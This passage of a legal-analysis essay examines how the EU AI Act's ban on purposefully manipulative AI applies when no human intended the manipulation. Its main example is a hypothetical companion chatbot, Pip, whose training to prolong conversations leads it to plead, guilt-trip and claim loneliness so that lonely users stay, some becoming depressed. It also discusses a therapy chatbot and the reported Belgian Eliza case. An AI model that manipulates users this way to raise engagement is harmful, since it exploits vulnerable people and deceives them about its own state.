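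The words "purposefully" and "effect" do not strictly contradict each other, because "purposefully" applies to the technique and "effect" applies to the change in people's behaviour. Suppose an online casino deliberately plays music that makes its customers anxious, expecting only to make the games more exciting, and many of them bet money they had meant to keep. The casino chose a manipulative technique on purpose, but changing how much people bet was not its objective. The ban can still apply because it also covers effects. A rival casino might let software try hundreds of soundtracks and keep the most profitable one, which happens to be the same. If "purposefully" refers to a human purpose, the ban does not cover the rival, because nobody there chose to make customers anxious.

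### How the Commission reads "purposefully"

The Act begins with numbered recitals, which explain its rules but are not rules themselves. According to *Recital 29*, a provider or deployer can breach the ban without intending to cause significant harm. But a person can intend to distort someone's behaviour without intending any harm, and the recital is less clear about whether the ban requires that intention. Under the recital, an intention to distort should not be assumed where the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider could not control or reasonably foresee. A strict-intent theorist could argue that this caveat would be pointless if intention did not matter.

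The Commission instead treats outside factors as a matter of causation. If a user becomes depressed because of events in his own life that the provider could not have known about, the system did not cause the change in his behaviour. The Commission considers an intention to distort behaviour sufficient for the ban but not necessary, because the article also covers effects. But that argument concerns only the distortion, and does not explain why a technique can count as *purposefully* manipulative without anyone intending it to manipulate.

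The Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. The word "objectively" makes the purpose a property of the technique rather than of the provider's state of mind. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The grammar of the article gives this reading some support, since the subject of "deploys" is the AI system and not its provider.

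The Commission describes two ways a system might learn such techniques. One is through training on human feedback, if manipulating people earns better feedback. The therapy chatbot, for example, learned this way to encourage gullible clients. Its encouragement has an objective aim in a fairly clear sense, because training favoured it for its effect on those clients. Pepp and colleagues proposed much the same condition for manipulation by something without a mind.

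The other way is through training data that contains many examples of manipulation. This fits the definition less well. A chatbot trained on thousands of guilt trips may produce one because they are common, whether or not they work. The word "purposefully" should exclude this case if it excludes any.

The Commission does exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. Whether a guilt trip is *purposefully* manipulative then depends on how careful the company was, the same odd result as attributing the designers' recklessness to a chatbot.

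Courts might not follow the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### A chatbot that discourages goodbyes

Tess runs a company that sells a chatbot companion called Pip. When users try to end a conversation, Pip says it will be lonely, asks what it did wrong, or promises to reveal a secret if they stay. Most users stay a few minutes longer. Some of the loneliest talk until three in the morning, stop seeing their friends and become seriously depressed.

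Now consider three suppositions about Tess:

- **She wanted this.** She told her writers to make users feel guilty about leaving, because longer conversations sell more subscriptions.
- **She knew of the risk.** The company trained Pip to prolong conversations, without specifying how. A test report warned her that Pip had begun to plead with users and that some were becoming dependent on it. She released it anyway.
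- **She did not know.** The company trained Pip in the same way, but nobody ever read what it wrote to people who were leaving.

In each case, Tess's company places Pip on the market. If she wanted the pleas, they are purposefully manipulative on any reading of the ban. If she didn't, the result depends on whether a court accepts the Commission's definition. Training favoured the pleas because they kept people talking, so the pleas have an objective aim even though nobody chose them.

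Pip's claim to be lonely may also count as deceptive. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which the word "purposefully" does not apply. Tess could answer that her users know Pip is software, and the Commission does count disclosing this as a precaution. But Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and a person can feel guilty about abandoning a character she knows isn't real.

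The pleas must also distort behaviour. If Tess wanted users to stay because they felt guilty, that was her objective. The effect is enough even if she didn't, so an inspector need not decide whether Pip itself has an objective. The Commission does allow that a system can have one.

The pleas less clearly impair an *informed* decision, because a user who talks until three in the morning knows what time it is. The article's wording suits trickery better than pressure. The Commission partly addresses this problem by referring to "informed and autonomous" decisions, and by holding that an informed person understands how the system may be affecting her behaviour. A user who thinks she is staying because Pip needs her doesn't understand how the system is affecting her.

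Inspectors normally consider the average person in the group that a system targets, but they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. That would matter if Pip pleaded only with the few users who give in.

Finally, the harm must be significant. Serious depression qualifies, but a few minutes of lost sleep do not. The Commission gives two companion apps as examples. One meets the threshold because it makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The other does not, because it uses human-like features to hold people's attention without causing unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

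To decide whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission asks in particular whether the company could have foreseen it and what it did to prevent it. If Tess read the warning, she foresaw the harm. If she never looked, she probably should have, because her company trained a companion for lonely people to prolong conversations and didn't check how it did so. The Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise dangerously hard. The ban applies if the provider could expect some users to follow the advice and took no appropriate precautions, even if it didn't intend this.

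The table adds a version of Tess who did not know about the pleas although her company tested Pip carefully.

| | Strict-intent view: does Tess manipulate users? | Aim-plus-recklessness view: does she? | Does the ban apply, on the Commission's reading, if serious harm is likely? | Does it apply if users lose only a few minutes' sleep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the pleas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
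| She knew of the risk | No, unless accepting a risk counts as intending the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| She did not know, and nobody checked | No | Only if "reckless" includes indifference, and she was indifferent | Probably | No |
| She did not know, despite careful tests and safeguards | No | No | Probably not | No |

### Manipulation without significant harm

On the Commission's reading, the law is closer to Baron's view than to the strict-intent view, since it applies to a provider who knew of the risk and went ahead. But it also applies to a provider who was unaware of the risk and would have been horrified to learn of it. The law treats techniques much as the influence-centred view does, but holds companies to a standard like the negligence rule Ayres and Balkin recommend.

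Unlike Baron and the strict-intent theorists, the law requires harm. If Tess plans to make users feel guilty so that they stay for ten more minutes, she manipulates them on either view, but the ban does not apply. The ban also does not apply to another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission reasons that the benefit to their health outweighs the discomfort. Renzo would object that the chatbot's makers still use these people, even if for their own good.

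However, the harm requirement limits what the ban covers and does not define manipulation. The Commission accepts that systems can be manipulative without being likely to cause significant harm, but says this ban does not cover them. It wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

EU consumer law covers some of what the AI Act's ban doesn't. It prohibits misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have taken, and it doesn't require significant harm. If Pip's pleas stop users from cancelling their subscriptions, Tess may break consumer law even if the users' sleep doesn't suffer. The same is probably true of Leila's hotel website, with its pre-ticked box for insurance. Under the AI Act, the number of victims counts towards significant harm, but the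 Commission also expects the effect on each person to be significant, and the price of one policy probably isn't.

### Whose purpose?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a definition of "purposefully" while the Act was still a draft. Like the Commission, they look for the purpose in the system rather than in its provider, but they require more. Drawing on Carroll and colleagues, they look for an incentive, intent and covertness. Under their test for intent, which resembles Ashton's, a system must predict that its action will cause an outcome that benefits the system.

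These requirements could clear Pip if nobody at the company planned the pleas. Like the recommender that acted out of habit, Pip may have learned to plead without predicting anything about the user. An inspector applying this test would have to find out what Pip predicts. On the Commission's reading, she could instead look at what the company rewarded in training and what Pip learned to do, which is much easier.

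Covertness causes a different problem, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, because guilt trips like Pip's can manipulate people in plain sight.

Franklin and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the Act should protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. After a year with Pip, a user may no longer want to see her friends. She never tries to leave, so Pip doesn't have to plead with her to stay. The Act's final text still mentions only behaviour, although the Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, as well as harm that takes a long time to appear.

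In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) is closer to the strict-intent view. He holds that a manipulator intends to change someone's decision, has an incentive to do so and can plausibly deny it. The incentive may come from another person or system, and he points out that companies profit when chatbots keep people engaged. One could likewise attribute the designers' intention to the chatbot.

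Krook's main example shows why this would not achieve much. In 2023 a Belgian man reportedly killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations about climate change with a chatbot named Eliza. Krook calls this almost a textbook case of AI manipulation. But he also describes the chatbot as mirroring the man's own words and reasoning, which requires no intent. Its designers may have intended people to keep talking, but that is very different from intending to deepen anyone's despair. Intending to hold people's attention can't be enough to count as manipulative intent, since novelists intend that too.

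Under the Commission's reading, it is more useful to ask whether training favoured Eliza's mirroring because it kept people talking. If it did, the technique has an objective aim. If mirroring was only a by-product of learning to continue a text, it looks incidental, and the outcome depends on the company's precautions.

Krook doubts that the Act will prevent this kind of harm, because the harm can build up over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Recital 29 expressly includes harm that accumulates, so the main difficulty is proving what caused it. An inspector would have to show that a user's depression came from Pip rather than from the loneliness that led her to download it.

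### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It also described enforcement as widely scattered, with several authorities sharing responsibility even within one country.

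The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would probably supervise Pip if Tess's company built it on its own model, but a national authority would if the company bought the model from someone else.

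The amendment leaves Article 5(1)(a) unchanged, but it adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. In them, the legislators specified when an unintended outcome breaks the rules, which they had left unclear for manipulation. A provider breaks the new rules if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system to generate such material.

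If the same test applied to manipulation, Tess would be liable for wanting the pleas, for ignoring the warning and probably for failing to check. The Commission's reading leads to the same results. But her lawyers might argue that the legislators knew how to write a rule about foreseeable outcomes and still left the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a), so it must require something more. This argument is not very strong, because the European Union limited the new test to the new bans and was not reconsidering manipulation. It would still give the Court of Justice a reason to look closely at a word that the Commission has interpreted broadly.
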